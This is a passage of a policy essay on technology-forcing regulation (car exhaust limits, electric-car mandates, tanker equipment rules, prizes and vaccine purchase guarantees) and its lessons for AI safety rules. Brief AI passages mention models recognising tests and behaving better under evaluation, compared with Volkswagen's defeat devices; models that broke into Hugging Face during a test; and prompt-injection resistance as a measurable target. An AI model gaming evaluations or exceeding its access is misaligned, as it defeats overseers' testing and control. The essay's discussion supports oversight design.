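In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the future nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. Japan kept a nitrogen oxide limit about as strict as 0.4 grams per mile and put it into force in 1978. According to *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006), Japanese companies developed a three-way system in 1977, when they still lagged behind American and European carmakers in technology. Most new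 American cars had three-way converters by 1981, but the 0.4 limit took effect in the United States only in 1994.

The American law missed its deadlines but still worked. New cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than they were in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026).

### What the patents show

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. The annual number rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 until the late 1980s. It then climbed again as Congress prepared and passed stricter limits in 1990.

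They measured how strict the rules were using official estimates of what the equipment cost. A 90 per cent cut in emissions cost about $746 per car, and the limits introduced in 1994 added about $97. Higher costs went with more patents in 1970–73 and again in 1990–93, and the link was stronger in the first period, when the law required more. This held after they allowed for growth in car patents generally. One weakness is that the cost of the equipment also depends on how clever the inventors were. The study also lacks a comparison group as good as the one in Dugoua's study of CFC substitutes. But the slump in patents while the government was postponing its limits fits the idea that firms invent when they expect a rule to hold.

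Companies outside the car industry invented much of the technology. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) found that suppliers were important innovators in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over. Tao and colleagues describe how one supplier, Johnson Matthey, developed a catalytic converter because it expected the American limits to create demand. Johnson Matthey was a British precious metals company that knew little about the car market.

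Supporters of strict rules often argue that such rules also give a country's own companies a lead over foreign rivals. The 2007 patent study supports this only for the early 1970s. After accounting for foreign companies' patents, it found that the 1990 law gave American firms no clear advantage.

### Why most carmakers believed the threat

In 1970 the US highway safety agency ordered carmakers to install automatic protection for people in front seats by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. The same companies also faced the exhaust mandate, but GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped offering them. Airbags returned as standard equipment in the late 1980s, when more buyers wanted them.

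Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to how the two agencies could enforce their rules. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers lobbied it to do so. The EPA could grant only the short delays the law allowed, and longer ones required an act of Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this explanation overlooks the technology itself, because carmakers and their suppliers had to do very different work for the two devices. They also found that stricter safety rules led to more safety patents. The weaker safety mandate seems to have produced inventions without getting them into cars, so patent counts alone can make a policy look more successful than it was.

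The EPA's threat was not perfectly credible either. Selling uncertified cars carried a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost. Imposing fines that large on Detroit would have closed factories, as the judges in 1973 understood. In an earlier paper, described in *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave suggested that Chrysler may not have invested in research because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the law. Ford and GM invested heavily. Ruckelshaus's compromise probably made the threat more believable, since he could enforce a limit in one state without shutting down the industry.

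### How the American limits spread

Any company that wanted to sell cars in the United States had to meet American limits, wherever it built the cars. Japan, which exported many cars there, tightened its own rules soon afterwards. Germany and Britain, the main European exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which exported few cars to the United States, vetoed the idea, and Europe adopted weaker limits. The European Community did not set limits strict enough to require catalytic converters on all new cars until the early 1990s.

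Exporters had reason to want stricter rules at home. Running separate production lines for clean and dirty cars is expensive, but a company that builds only clean ones can lose customers at home to competitors selling cheaper, dirtier cars. So once a company has paid for the clean technology, it lobbies its own government to make that technology mandatory. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", because other American states had copied California in a similar way.

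Saikawa tested whether export markets explained why countries adopted limits on car exhaust, using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Countries that sent more of their car exports to places with limits were more likely to adopt limits themselves. Her estimate implies that a country sending all its car exports to such places was about six times as likely to adopt limits in a given year as one sending none. Countries with a weak position in export markets were also more likely to adopt limits, which she attributes to competition with other exporters. Foreign aid and growing traffic pollution made no measurable difference, although she had to estimate traffic pollution from carbon dioxide emissions.

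Adopting exhaust limits also seemed to benefit countries' car trade. When both the exporting and the importing country had limits, car exports between them were roughly twice as high as when only the exporter did. This advantage was not clear for trade among developing countries, and it shrank for rich countries as more countries adopted limits.

Saikawa concludes that car regulation was a race to the top, with countries tightening their rules to compete. China is a difficult case for this argument because its carmakers exported very little when it adopted European limits in 2000. In *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, Saikawa and Urpelainen argue instead that a country with many foreign-owned factories can use strict limits to make the foreign companies bring in better technology. This strategy also serves the country's own interest, but it depends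 on foreign investment rather than exports.

Fuel also linked countries. Leaded petrol ruins a converter, so drivers whose cars had one could travel only where they could buy unleaded petrol. Each country that introduced unleaded petrol made converters more practical for its neighbours, which is the kind of increasing return that creates a tipping point.

The race to the top has a limit that matters for AI. Saikawa expects it only for standards that apply to the product itself, because customs officers can turn away a car that fails. A country's rule on river pollution from its own factories gives foreign factories no such reason to change.

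### California's electric cars

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter emission limits than the rest of the country if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may adopt the same limits. In 1990 California required that zero-emission cars, which in practice meant battery cars, make up 2 per cent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998 and 10 per cent by 2003.

The lead-acid batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range. California dropped the early targets in 1996, and later let hybrids and very clean petrol cars count towards the rest. Carmakers sued, and a judge blocked the rule for a time in 2002. GM leased out about 1,100 of its EV1 electric cars, then took them back and crushed most. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation*, calls the mandate an example of overreach and says it led to a decade of lobbying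 and lawsuits but few new vehicles. Catalytic converters had worked in the laboratory before 1970, and a mandate could push companies to make them durable and cheap, but in 1990 nobody had a battery that was close to good enough.

The battery came from consumer electronics. Sony put lithium-ion cells in video cameras in 1991, and Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of cells of the kind used in laptops. California then tightened its rule again, setting targets of 4.5 per cent by 2018 and 22 per cent by 2025 (International Council on Clean Transportation [ICCT], 2017). The targets were measured in credits, and one long-range car could earn several, so companies needed to sell fewer electric cars than the percentages suggest.

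Companies that fell short could buy credits from those that had more than they needed. The ICCT thinks it is no coincidence that Tesla comes from California. The mandate helped the company survive, though it wasn't responsible for the battery. In 2020, Tesla's first profitable year, it earned about $1.6 billion from selling credits under various governments' rules, more than its $0.7 billion profit.

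China adapted the Californian system in 2017. Carmakers had to earn credits equal to 10 per cent of their conventional car sales in 2019, and the target reached 38 per cent in 2025. The rule also covered foreign brands, so Volkswagen and GM had to sell electric cars or buy credits to stay in the world's largest car market. China also spent about $230 billion on subsidies from 2009 to 2023, by one American estimate, which makes the effect of the credit rule hard to isolate. A working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review found that 117 Chinese cities under stricter clean-air requirements produced more green car patents than other cities after new emission limits in 2016. Some of the biggest cities also made it much easier to register an electric car than a petrol one, so the emission limits may not explain the whole difference.

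Electric cars rose from 2 per cent of world car sales in 2018 to 18 per cent in 2023, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Gessner's *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*. The shares for 2025, including plug-in hybrids, vary widely.

| | Approximate electric share of new cars, 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | half |
| European Union | just over a quarter |
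| United States | a tenth |
| World | a quarter |

In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that revoked California's waivers, including one that had allowed the state to require that 35 per cent of 2026 models be electric, plug-in hybrid or hydrogen, and to end sales of purely petrol cars by 2035. California and ten other states sued. Congress also ended the $7,500 tax credit for electric car buyers at the end of September, and the share of new American cars that ran only on batteries fell from about 10 per cent in the third quarter to about 6 per cent in the fourth. In December Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges, mostly on its electric car business.

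Ford misjudged demand as well as politics, but its losses will make other companies more cautious about investing early to meet a mandate. California's independent inventors had learned the same caution in the 1960s. Saikawa found that no country ever repealed its first exhaust limits, perhaps because by then converters were cheap and every company used them. Electric cars had not reached that point in the United States.

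The race has continued elsewhere despite American withdrawal. BYD, a Chinese company, sold more battery cars than Tesla in 2025. But the United States had already put a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, so American companies can keep selling petrol cars at home without that competition. A country with a large enough market can stay out of a race to the top for a long time, though its companies then find it harder to sell abroad.

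### Volkswagen's cars could recognise the test

Regulators measured exhaust by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised a test by signs such as this pattern and a steering wheel that did not move. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit.

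Researchers at West Virginia University, working for ICCT, discovered the problem in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California refused to certify its 2016 diesels. The software was in about 11 million cars, most of them in Europe, where Hart says authorities seem to have trusted the company to comply. Fines, repairs and compensation cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

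A similar case arose in the 1990s. The Independent Institute recounts that the EPA sued the main American makers of heavy diesel engines, which passed the official test but switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving mode on long motorway drives. Hart attributes such cases to weak enforcement, which rewards companies for inventing ways around a rule. Europe's response to the Volkswagen scandal included tests on real roads, and Gessner found that suppliers more exposed to tighter rules after the scandal patented more zero-emission technology.

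### What an AI safety mandate would need

A technology-forcing law for AI would need a target that outsiders can measure. Exhaust limits in grams per mile worked because any laboratory could repeat the test and companies could choose how to meet them. A comparable rule might require an AI agent to ignore instructions hidden in emails in at least 999 of 1,000 standard attacks. Developers don't know how to guarantee this today, but they could compete to achieve it. Nobody has a similar measure for the chance that people lose control of a powerful system, so a law ordering companies to cut that chance by 90 per cent would leave them arguing about what it meant.

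Even a good measure would face the Volkswagen problem, even if no one intended to cheat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Regulators would need an equivalent of testing cars on the road, such as checking samples of what deployed systems do. They would also have to change the attacks used in tests regularly because attackers, unlike exhaust gas, adapt.

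The market would also have to be worth entering. The United States, China and the European Union are all large enough, and the EU already has rules that can keep AI models off its market. Companies do sometimes stay out of a market, as Meta did when it withheld some models from Europe in 2024. A bigger gap is that sales rules cover only what companies sell. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. Developers can also publish a model for anyone to download, and governments would find a file much harder to stop at the border than a car.

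Finally, a regulator must be able to refuse permission and withstand the consequences. The EPA could do this because no car could legally go on sale without its certificate, and because it had learned enough to question what companies told it. It gave most weight to witnesses who testified against their own financial interest. An AI regulator could look for similar testimony, for instance from a company that sells safeguards but admits they are not ready. It could also start with one use, such as agents that handle bank payments, as Ruckelshaus started with California. A refusal there would cost the developer some sales without shutting down its whole business, so the developer would be more likely to believe that the regulator would refuse.

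## Oil tankers: requiring equipment instead of limiting discharges

The American exhaust limits were a performance rule, which sets a result and lets firms choose how to achieve it. An equipment rule specifies what a firm must install. The exhaust limits worked because the EPA could test a car before it went on sale, but nobody could check what a tanker's crew discharged at night in the middle of an ocean. Governments tried both kinds of rule on tankers, and the shipping industry largely ignored the performance rule but obeyed the equipment rule, even though the equipment cost owners more.

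### Limits that nobody could enforce at sea

An empty tanker rides too high to sail safely, so it takes on seawater as ballast. For decades crews pumped this water into the empty cargo tanks and washed other tanks with more seawater. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and crews pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimated that this leftover oil was about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as entered the sea from accidents.

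Oil discharged at sea can drift a long way, so a ship could foul the beaches of a country it never visited. Under a 1954 convention that Britain had promoted, ships could not discharge mixtures with more than 100 parts of oil per million near the coast. But an observer in an aircraft could not measure the concentration of oil in a ship's wake. Even if a coastal state had good evidence, it usually had to pass the case to the flag state, the country where the ship was registered. The flag state had little reason to punish its own shipping industry.

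In the 1960s oil companies promoted a method called "load on top". The crew let the oil and water separate, pumped the water out from underneath, and loaded the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. Governments rewrote the limits in 1969 to suit this method. A tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a ballast voyage. For a ship that carried 100,000 tons, that meant less than 7 tons instead of 400. The text of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954) records that these amendments took effect only in January 1978.

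Inspectors could have checked the limit for the whole voyage when a tanker arrived to collect oil. If its tanks were clean, it had almost certainly broken the limit, because no crew could get them that clean legally. But the inspectors would have had to work in oil-exporting countries, which had little reason to delay their customers' ships to protect other countries' beaches. Load on top also depended on the crew's vigilance and was hard to monitor, according to *Tanker Spills* (1991), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government.

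By Mitchell's figures, careful crews could save oil worth about $17,000 per voyage. The oil belonged to the cargo owner, so an oil company that ran its own ships kept the saving, while an independent shipowner did the extra work for someone else's benefit. Oil companies' surveys in the 1970s found that average discharges exceeded the legal limit, and by much more on independent tankers.

### Tanks that a surveyor could see

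By the late 1970s the United States had replaced Britain as the main advocate of stricter rules. A series of accidents in and near American waters in the winter of 1976–77 increased the pressure for them. In 1978 a conference strengthened the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which states had negotiated in 1973. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, administers MARPOL.

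MARPOL required two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast normally doesn't touch oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil from the cargo, which dissolves the residue so the crew can pump it ashore with the rest of the oil. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

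Most shipping states objected to segregated tanks, which added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage without any financial benefit to the owner. They accepted the tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

MARPOL also kept the discharge limits, so both kinds of rule applied to the same countries over the same period. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) used this overlap to compare compliance with each. Owners had strong financial reasons to break either rule, but they complied with the equipment rule far more often. By 1991 well over 90 per cent of the large tankers in each age group had the equipment required for their age.

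Crude oil washing recovers oil that can be sold, so some owners might have installed it anyway. Segregated tanks are a better test of the rule's effect because they earned nothing. In 1990 only about 35 per cent of tankers had them, and many of the rest were too old for the rule to apply. Owners installed these tanks when the rule required them and rarely otherwise.

Mitchell attributes the difference to how the equipment rule made ships easy to check and penalties credible, used existing inspection systems, and prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards. An owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks needed a shipyard to build the ship and a classification society to approve the plans. Classification societies are private bodies that set construction standards and survey ships, and insurers offer better rates for ships the societies approve. The flag state, or a society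 acting for it, then had to issue a certificate, which was valid for five years if the ship passed annual inspections.

Port officials could check the certificate and inspect the ship. If the equipment was missing, they could hold the ship in port, where it earned nothing, without waiting for the flag state to prosecute. An owner who wanted to break the equipment rule also had to do so before the ship sailed, with the knowledge of several companies that had reputations to protect, whereas a captain could break the discharge limit at night on any voyage with only his crew watching.

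### Equipment that a crew can bypass

Segregated tanks work even if the crew is careless. Other equipment works only if someone runs it properly, and ships continued to discharge oil illegally. *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, an OECD report (Crist, 2003), cites an estimate that ships' routine operations illegally released more than eight times as much oil every year as the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in Alaska in 1989. The largest source was sludge from the heavy fuel that ships burn in their engines. Crews could treat the waste on board or pay to unload it in port, but dumping it was cheaper. In Crist's examples, neglecting the equipment saved a ship between about $50,000 and $400,000 a year.

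A fine deters illegal oil discharges only if its amount times the chance of getting caught exceeds what the owner saves. If an owner saves $100,000 a year and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $1 million.

Port inspectors catch many of the worst ships. Ports in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region share their findings and choose which ships to board based on risk. But where inspection is weak, a bad operator runs little risk of being caught. Crist also notes that competition has led some classification societies to cut corners to keep clients. Safety auditors chosen and paid by the AI companies they audit could face the same temptation.

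### The United States requires double hulls

In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship had a single hull, so only one layer of steel separated the oil from the sea. A double hull adds a second layer with an empty space between the two, so a minor grounding may tear the outer layer without reaching the oil.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 without waiting for an international agreement. The law required new tankers to have double hulls to enter American waters and phased out existing single-hull tankers there by 2010, with some exceptions until 2015. It had great influence abroad because the United States accounted for about 30 per cent of the oil moving by sea, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). Foreign-owned or foreign-registered ships carried almost all American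 seaborne crude imports.

In November 1990 the United States proposed a similar rule to the IMO, which adopted one in 1992. The IMO rule rested on the same principles as the American law, but MarineLink's *Double Hull Update* reported technical differences. For example, the IMO accepted alternative designs that protected the sea equally well. The United States never fully gave way on these differences. In 2002, when an IMO amendment was about to bind the country automatically, it formally declared that its own law would remain its standard, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Approval Needed Before Double Hull Requirements Will Apply to Oil Tankers* (2002).

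### Why a ship without the equipment loses value

Tankers of the same size are largely interchangeable, and a ship may work for 25 years under several owners. Each port that refuses single-hull ships therefore lowers their price everywhere, because any buyer has fewer places to send them.

Suppose a piece of safety equipment costs $5 million, and a ship without it loses $1 million in lifetime earnings for every 5 per cent of the world's oil trade it cannot serve. If countries with 10 per cent of the trade require the equipment, an owner who leaves it out saves $5 million and loses $2 million. If a country with 30 per cent requires it, the owner loses $6 million, so installing it is worthwhile even on a ship that may never go there.

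Requiring double hulls also costs each country less as more countries do it. The first country to require them has few ships to choose from and may pay more for its oil. Once most ships have double hulls, another country can require them at little extra cost. This falling cost created the tipping point in the ten-country example.

A country that stays out of the agreement may also receive the ships that others reject. The National Research Council pointed out that the American law would keep old single-hull tankers away from the United States without forcing owners to scrap them. The MARPOL rule, by contrast, forced them out of international trade at 30 years of age. MARPOL also requires its members to give no more favourable treatment to ships from non-member countries, so an owner cannot escape the rules by registering a ship in one of those countries.

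Discharge limits have no such tipping point. If one country policed its own waters perfectly, captains could empty their tanks somewhere else.

The double-hull case does not prove that port rules would have spread without a treaty, because the international rule followed the American one so quickly. Few countries could have started the process alone. In 1991 the National Research Council found that only one other country, Finland, went beyond the international rules on tanker design, by putting a large surcharge on crude oil arriving in single-hull ships. But a similar sequence followed the Erika and Prestige tanker disasters off Europe in 1999 and 2002. The European Union moved to ban single-hull tankers sooner than the international rule required, and the IMO then brought its own dates forward.

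### Fewer spills, for several reasons

ITOPF, a non-profit body that represents most of the world's tanker owners, counts accidental spills of at least seven tonnes. The table uses figures from ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026).

| Period | Average spills per year | Total oil spilled (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 79 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 45 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 36 | 1,134,000 |
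| 2000s | 18 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 6 | 164,000 |
| 2020–25 | 7 | 42,000 |

In 2025 there were six spills, three of them larger than 700 tonnes, and the total was about 4,000 tonnes. Most of the oil spilled comes from a few disasters. The tanker Sanchi alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the oil spilled in the 2010s.

These figures exclude deliberate discharges, so they cannot show whether segregated ballast tanks kept the sea cleaner. The number of spills had already fallen by more than half between the 1970s and the 1990s, when most tankers still had single hulls, so double hulls can explain only part of the decline. Spills in American waters also fell between 1991 and 1995, before the Oil Pollution Act had forced any ship to retire. The National Research Council credited that fall to other changes, including stricter inspections and shipowners' fear of the financial consequences of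 a spill. The Act had raised owners' liability, which may have reduced spills before its hull requirement had any effect.

Radar, traffic control and better crew training also helped. Groundings caused 30 per cent of spills in the 1970s but 8 per cent since 2010. Better navigation can prevent groundings, and a double hull can stop a grounding from causing a spill, so either could have lowered that share. Double hulls probably contributed to the later fall, since calculations show that a well-designed one releases much less oil in a collision or grounding, but nobody has isolated their effect.

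### What equipment rules get wrong

An equipment rule can fix one danger and worsen another. Segregated tanks take up space, so designers made ships deeper to carry the same cargo. The National Research Council reported in 1991 that in many of these designs, the amount of oil expected to escape in a grounding rose by up to 90 per cent. The negotiators knew about this problem when they wrote the rule.

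The double-hull requirement had a similar weakness. By the late 1990s, more than half of the double-hull tankers under 160,000 tons had undivided cargo tanks stretching across the whole width of the ship, which met every regulation. But on average these ships would release about twice as much oil in an accident as double-hull tankers with divided tanks, and some could become unstable while loading. The National Research Council recommended judging each design by how much oil it would probably lose in an accident. The IMO later adopted a rule of this kind for tankers delivered from 2010.

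That later rule is a performance rule, but officials can enforce it because they check the calculations before anyone builds the ship. Performance rules fail when the result depends on conduct that nobody can observe, and a government can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring performance earlier.

Equipment can also cost more than complying with discharge limits. Oil companies supported the limits as the cheaper way to protect the sea. In theory they were right, but the limits worked only if captains obeyed them. Double hulls cost more, about $30 billion over 20 years for the world fleet, although this came to only about 10 cents per barrel. Barrett accepts a similar loss of efficiency in climate policy. He argues that negotiators should first work out what kinds of obligation they can enforce, and only then decide what to require.

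The more serious objection to relying on competition instead of treaties is that MARPOL is a binding treaty. Competition between shipowners had not produced segregated tanks, and it rewarded owners who avoided the expense. The treaty set a common standard for shipyards and gave ports a certificate to check. It needed no world police force because each port could enforce it by refusing or detaining ships. The American law shows that a large importer can begin this process without a treaty.

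### Which AI safety measures could an inspector see?

The closest AI equivalent of a ballast tank is a physical device that works without much cooperation from its owner, such as a meter built into a data-centre chip to measure its computing. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could require manufacturers to install the meter. Using it to verify an agreement between rivals raises problems of secrecy and tampering, but an inspector could at least see whether a chip had one.

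The largest data centres are also visible, because they need huge buildings and power supplies. A government could require companies to run their most dangerous tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet, and an inspector could check the cables. A software setting that blocks internet access would be easier to change after the inspector left, much as ships' crews bypass waste equipment.

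Logged tests are less reliable. A log can show that a company tested a given version of a model on a given day, especially if the testing system writes the record automatically, but not that the testers tried hard to find problems. Ships also keep official records of how they handle oil, and American prosecutors have won convictions against many shipping companies for presenting false records in port.

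Training choices are much harder to see. A developer might reward a model for pleasing users even when it misleads them, and an outsider might see little sign of this in the finished model. Research effort is no easier to check. A company can report how many people work on safety, but an inspector cannot easily tell whether their work is useful or whether managers act on what they find. Rules about either would depend on the honesty of the people they govern, as the discharge limits did.

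Even when equipment is easy to see, a rule requiring it needs someone who can turn away those who lack it, as ports can with tankers. For AI, cloud companies could refuse uncertified chips, and large customers could refuse models without certified tests. But while a tanker has to dock somewhere to earn money, a state that makes its own chips and uses its own models at home does not need anyone else's permission.

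## Prizes and purchase guarantees: vaccines, and proposals for AI safety

Ports can enforce an equipment standard by turning away tankers that don't meet it, but no one has a similar way to exclude a state that builds AI systems for its own use. A prize doesn't require the power to exclude, and its sponsor can let every state use the winning solution.

Sponsors can also promise to buy a product before it is ready, as six donors did for a pneumonia vaccine. Their promise got the vaccine to poor countries unusually fast but probably did little to speed up its invention. That difference matters for AI because some safety tools don't exist yet, while others exist but aren't used.

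### The longitude reward

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000, a fortune at the time, for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east-west position, at sea. Captains who misjudged it ran onto rocks. To win the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. It also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", but nobody defined that phrase.

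The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows the time at the home port can work out the longitude. John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, spent decades building a clock that could keep accurate time at sea. In 1764 his watch reached Barbados with an error of 39 seconds, about a third of what the rules allowed.

The Board of Longitude, which judged the contest, objected that one excellent watch did not prove that other craftsmen could make more. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half the money for explaining how the watch worked and the rest once others had made copies. One of the judges, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method that used the position of the moon, and he ran a later trial in which the watch did badly. Harrison received most of the remaining money only in 1773, when he was 80, through a special vote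 of Parliament.

The Board's worry was reasonable, since a navy needs hundreds of watches. But by the time Parliament defined "useful", Harrison had spent most of his working life on the problem and could do little except complain, eventually to the king.

### When a prize works

A prize suits a problem when the sponsor can describe a solution in advance and easily check whether a submission qualifies. The 1714 longitude prize's accuracy rule met both conditions, but its requirement that a method be "useful at sea" met neither.

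Prizes also work better when the sponsor can't predict who will succeed, because otherwise it could hire that person. In the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney points out that applicants often know things about their own chances that they can't prove to a funder. A prize avoids this problem because it pays only for success. When Britain offered the longitude prize in 1714, for example, few people would have expected a carpenter like John Harrison to solve the problem.

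Finally, solvers have to believe that the sponsor will pay, because they spend their own money first, which many can't afford to do. Delaney adds that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results, so rivals waste effort repeating each other's work. Smaller prizes for partial results, paid only if the winner publishes those results, would reduce both problems.

Most famous prizes are single cases, so it is hard to tell whether the money mattered. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) studied the yearly farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. For part of that period the Society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, so in those years it was not choosing fields because inventors were already busy in them.

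Prizes brought in many more entries and raised the quality of patents in the same field, and the effect on patents was clearest under the fixed rotation. These gains did not seem to come merely from inventors switching from other work. Medals had more effect than cash, perhaps because a medal helped to sell the machine and farmers already wanted better machines. A medal would do less for a safety device that no one wants to buy.

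### A guaranteed market for a vaccine

The pneumococcus bacterium causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it cost far too much for poor countries and did not cover all the strains common there.

Companies also had a reason to avoid this market even when donors were ready to pay. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and $2 a dose to make. Once it exists, buyers can offer $2.10, and the company will accept because a small profit is better than none. A company that foresees this won't spend the $500 million. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe this as a hold-up problem, like the one that discourages countries from investing in clean energy before climate talks.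 A buyer can solve it by committing to a price before the company invests.

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to do this, and in 2009 they signed the legal agreements. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme. The donors signed grant agreements with the World Bank, which promised to release the money on schedule even if a donor defaulted, so drug companies did not have to rely on six donors to keep their promises for a decade.

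By the end of 2019 every donor had paid in full except Britain, which had $30 million left to pay, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Russia had paid all of its $80 million, although it had fallen out badly with the other donors over Ukraine in 2014. This shows that a country can keep a pledge made through a neutral bank during a diplomatic crisis. But the sum was small and the cause was uncontroversial, so this is weak evidence of whether rivals would jointly fund something they both wanted to control.

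A company that joined had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the capacity it promised. In Gavi's example, a company that offers 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target of 200 million, is entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It receives this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses. Over ten years it would sell 500 million doses for $1.75 billion, and the extra $375 million would bring the average to $4.25 a dose.

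The link to capacity matters because a company with no competitor could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund if donors had simply added $3.50 to every dose until the money ran out.

The vaccines also cost more than the $1.5 billion fund. By the end of 2019, Gavi had spent $1.2 billion from the fund and another $3 billion from its ordinary budget, which covered most of the base price.

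### Faster delivery, not faster invention

The buyers ordered 7 million doses in 2010 and 161 million in 2019. Orders fell to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). By then 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved about 700,000 lives.

To estimate how much of this the commitment caused, they compared the vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received it.

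Kremer and colleagues accept that this comparison can't show what would have happened without the scheme, and they are not neutral, because they helped design it. But they argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective, at about $83 for each year of healthy life saved, that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the money.

Critics question whether the scheme spurred invention. The first two vaccines to qualify, from GSK and Pfizer, were already in late trials when donors chose the disease. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, found that both arrived about when the companies had expected before the scheme existed. A final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found no evidence of faster research on new vaccines. It credited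 the scheme with four-dose vials, which suit poor countries because they cost less per dose. It also found that GSK and Pfizer had spent about $500 million on extra capacity, though they had already planned at least part of that.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argues that the wrong companies gained. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) puts GSK and Pfizer's share of the fund at 82 per cent and the fall in their prices at only about 15 per cent over a decade. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less. But a low offer risks a refusal, and then children die. They calculate that, on plausible assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk of refusal.

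The donors also wanted a third manufacturer to bring the price down through competition, and the buyers held back part of the fund for it. Boston Consulting Group thinks GSK and Pfizer expanded less as a result. There were shortages from 2012 to 2014, and MSF cites an estimate that 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine because of them.

The third vaccine came from the Serum Institute of India in 2020, five years later than planned, at $2 a dose. The institute won $75 million. Two days after it signed, the donors moved the rest of the fund's money to a new fund for COVID-19 (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). The pandemic makes that decision easy to defend, but companies still developing pneumococcal vaccines learned that donors may withdraw any money they haven't yet promised by contract.

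The evidence supports purchase guarantees as a way to build factories and get a nearly finished product to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. No one has tested whether they can speed up an invention that is still far off. Kremer and colleagues would like to see someone try, but they expect political obstacles, because companies with nearly finished products lobby for a commitment and politicians prefer a success that arrives while they are still in office.

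### Which states would pay for a prize

Unlike the vaccine donors, who were giving aid, rival states paying for AI safety would mostly be protecting themselves. Whether any of them paid would therefore depend on how much each stood to benefit.

Suppose two states would each gain $600 million from a safety method, and it takes a $1 billion prize to get someone to invent it. Now suppose instead that state A would gain $1.5 billion because it has more to lose from an accident.

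| | A and B each value the method at $600m | A values it at $1.5bn, B at $600m |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | Neither gains | Neither gains |
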